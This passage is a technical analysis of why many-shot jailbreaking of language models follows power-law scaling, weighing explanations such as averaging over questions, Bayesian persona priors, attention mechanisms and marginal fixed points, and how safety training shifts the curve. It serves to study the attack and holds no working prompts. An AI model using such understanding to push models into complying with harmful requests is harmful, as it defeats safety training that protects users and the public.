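*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) established this result for a related case, in which a model makes many separate attempts at a problem and succeeds if any attempt does. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. But minus the logarithm of the success rate averaged over many problems often falls as a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found exponential curves for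 individual problems in data from 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. They also proved that the power law appears only if the single-attempt success rates have the required density near zero.

The explanation also accounts for an exception, Llama 3 8B, which did not follow a power law on harmful requests. Every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of extremely resistant requests slowed the average down. On artificial data, estimating the exponent from the distribution of success rates gave about a tenth of the error of fitting a straight line.

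The exponential curve for each problem follows from independence when the attempts are separate, but for shots it depends on the disputed assumption that each shot adds the same amount of evidence. Researchers could test this assumption by plotting each question's NLL separately. If averaging explains the power law, the separate curves should fall increasingly steeply on logarithmic axes, and leaving out the questions whose NLL falls most slowly should steepen the average curve. In the even-spread example, leaving out the slowest tenth of the questions would lower the average after 100 shots from 0.01 to less than one in a million.

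Rates could also differ because some kinds of example are rare. If a question benefits only from examples of its own kind, the model will improve slowly on questions of rare kinds. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) works out a similar case for training data. The fraction not yet learned falls exponentially if all situations are equally common, but as a power law with an exponent of 0.5 if the frequency of the kth most common situation is proportional to 1/k².

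Some evidence weighs against applying such results directly to language models. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) analysed learning from texts generated by a set of grammatical rules. The frequencies of the rules set the exponent when the task was to classify the texts, but when the task was to predict the next token, they changed only local details of the curve, not its large-scale exponent. The analysis concerns training data, but NLL also measures next-token prediction, so a spread of rates may not determine the exponent for shots either.

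### Power laws on a single question

If individual questions also follow power laws, averaging over questions can't be the whole explanation. A Bayesian predictor can still produce a power law if its personas form a continuous range. The simple sum includes only two personas, one that always complies and one that never does. A more realistic model might spread its probability across personas that comply 90%, 99% or 99.9% of the time.

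The coin-tossing example of Baker and colleagues illustrates this case if heads stands for compliance and every example shows the assistant complying. Under their prior, the probability of a refusal after N examples is ½ / (N + 1), which is 5% after 9 examples and 0.5% after 99. The NLL of another compliant reply is about 1/(2N), a power law with exponent 1.

The examples are independent once the persona is fixed, and the updating follows Bayes' rule exactly, but each new example still provides less evidence because the remaining personas are harder to tell apart. One example of compliance helps a lot in distinguishing an assistant that always complies from one that complies half the time, but very little in distinguishing one that complies in 99% of cases from one that complies in 99.9%. The Bayesian account therefore gives a reason for the evidence from each example to shrink in proportion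 to 1/N, which the discount did not.

Suppose the prior density of the refusal rate θ is proportional to θ^(b−1) near zero, so that a larger b puts less weight on near-total compliance. The probability of a refusal after N compliant examples is then about b/N. Safety training that raised b would raise the curve's intercept without changing its exponent, which is again what Anil and colleagues observed. But this family of priors always gives an exponent of 1, and measured exponents vary.

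Anil and colleagues describe a mechanism that also gives an exponent of 1 but doesn't involve personas. In their toy model, one attention head averages a vector from each example and passes the result to the rest of the network. Random differences between examples add an error to this average that typically shrinks as 1/√N. Over many prompts, the effects of errors in opposite directions cancel to a first approximation. The remaining effect depends on the square of the error, so the expected success rate approaches its limit as 1/N.

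Attention to the beginning of the text could have the same effect. If an attention head gives the first token a fixed weight of 10 and each example a weight of 1, the first token's share of the attention after N examples is 10 / (N + 10). This share falls from 50% after 10 examples to 9% after 100, and for large N it is approximately proportional to 1/N. Anil and colleagues left testing these mechanisms in real models to future work.

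### How fast a system approaches an attractor

The attractor account faces a similar difficulty, because a system normally approaches an attractor exponentially. Let x be the distance from the settled state. Close to an ordinary attractor, each step multiplies that distance by a fixed number λ between 0 and 1, so after t steps:

xₜ = λᵗ · x₀

If λ is 0.9, 35% of the distance remains after 10 steps, 12% after 20 and 1.5% after 40. Each doubling of the number of steps removes a larger proportion of the remaining distance than the last. If the NLL is proportional to the distance, this is the same curve that constant evidence produces, and it fails for the same reason.

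A power law can arise at a marginal fixed point, where λ is exactly 1. The usual pull, which is proportional to the distance, has then vanished, and only a weaker pull remains. In the simplest case, the pull is proportional to the square of the distance:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − c·xₜ²

When the distance x is small, each step increases 1/x by about c. After a large number of steps t, 1/x is about ct, so x is about 1/(ct), which is a power law with an exponent of 1. If the pull is proportional to the cube of the distance instead of the square, 1/x² grows by about 2c per step and the exponent is 1/2. If it is proportional to the fourth power, the exponent is 1/3.

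When each reply copies the majority of three earlier ones, the loop reaches its tipping point at a pressure of one ninth, where it has a marginal fixed point. The captain's settled share there is 75%. A share that starts at 100% falls towards that value slowly, and is still about 2 points above it after 30 batches and about 1 point above it after 60. At a pressure of 11%, just below the tipping point, the share again approaches its settled value exponentially.

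This makes a marginal fixed point an unlikely explanation for a power law found in several models and on both harmful and harmless tasks. In each case, the model would have to be at or extremely near a tipping point, and safety training would have to raise the NLL without moving the model away from it. Some systems do keep themselves near a tipping point, but a defender of attractors would need to show that language models have a mechanism for this, because otherwise the same coincidence would have to occur in several models.

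The attractor account also has difficulty here because researchers supply the examples. The model's output isn't being fed back to it, so a pull that depends on that feedback can't affect the result. A defender could treat each example as one step of a process inside the network, but attention averages over the examples, and averaging doesn't repeat one fixed rule. The hundredth example moves the average by only about a hundredth of the difference between them, so the effect of a step changes as the context grows.

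Averaging can also explain the power law under the attractor account. If each question approaches its settled state exponentially at its own speed, an even spread of speeds makes the average distance from that state shrink as about 1/N, as it does for evidence. A power law in averaged data therefore doesn't favour either account. To support the attractor account, researchers would have to find the power law in text that a model generates for itself, and then show that a disturbed conversation returns at the speed the curve implies.

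### Whether anyone has derived the exponent

A complete explanation would predict the exponent as well as the shape of the curve. The mechanisms so far either give an exponent of 1 or make it depend on a quantity nobody has yet measured for shots, such as the density of slow questions.

The exponent varies with the task and is not always 1. *Scaling Laws and In-Context Learning* (2025) measured how errors fell with the number of examples on artificial tasks. The exponent was 0.98 for linear regression, 0.51 for a version in which only a few inputs matter, and 0.43 for decision trees. The first two are close to the values of 1 and 0.5 that marginal fixed points can produce, but the paper attributes the differences between exponents to how hard each task is to learn from examples.

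The exponent may also depend on the size of the model. Anil and colleagues found larger exponents in larger models of the Claude 2.0 family. But for an older family of models, they could fit the results on a set of harmless questions and a set of mathematics problems using one exponent for every size, letting only the floor vary. This simpler law did not fit the psychopathy questions. Any derivation would have to explain why size affects the speed of learning only in some cases.

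*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) shows what a successful derivation could look like, though it addresses a different problem, how loss falls as training data grows. It predicts the exponent of the training curve from two exponents that describe the text. The first, γ, describes how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text. The second, β, describes how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. The predicted exponent is γ/(2β), with no other parameters to fit, and it is consistent with the curves of trained models.

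None of these papers does the same for many-shot jailbreaking. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) states that the mechanism "remains unexplained" and treats the examples as roughly like a small amount of fine-tuning. That view doesn't by itself determine an exponent either. In simple linear models, training reduces each component of the error exponentially at its own rate, so the power-law exponent would again depend on how those rates are distributed.

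The averaging explanation is probably the easiest to turn into a prediction. Researchers could estimate each question's rate from its first 20 shots, calculate the exponent that the distribution of rates implies, and check it against the average NLL at 200 shots. They would have to estimate the slowest rates accurately, because the questions with those rates determine the result at large N. This would be difficult, because the NLL of those questions has changed least after 20 shots.
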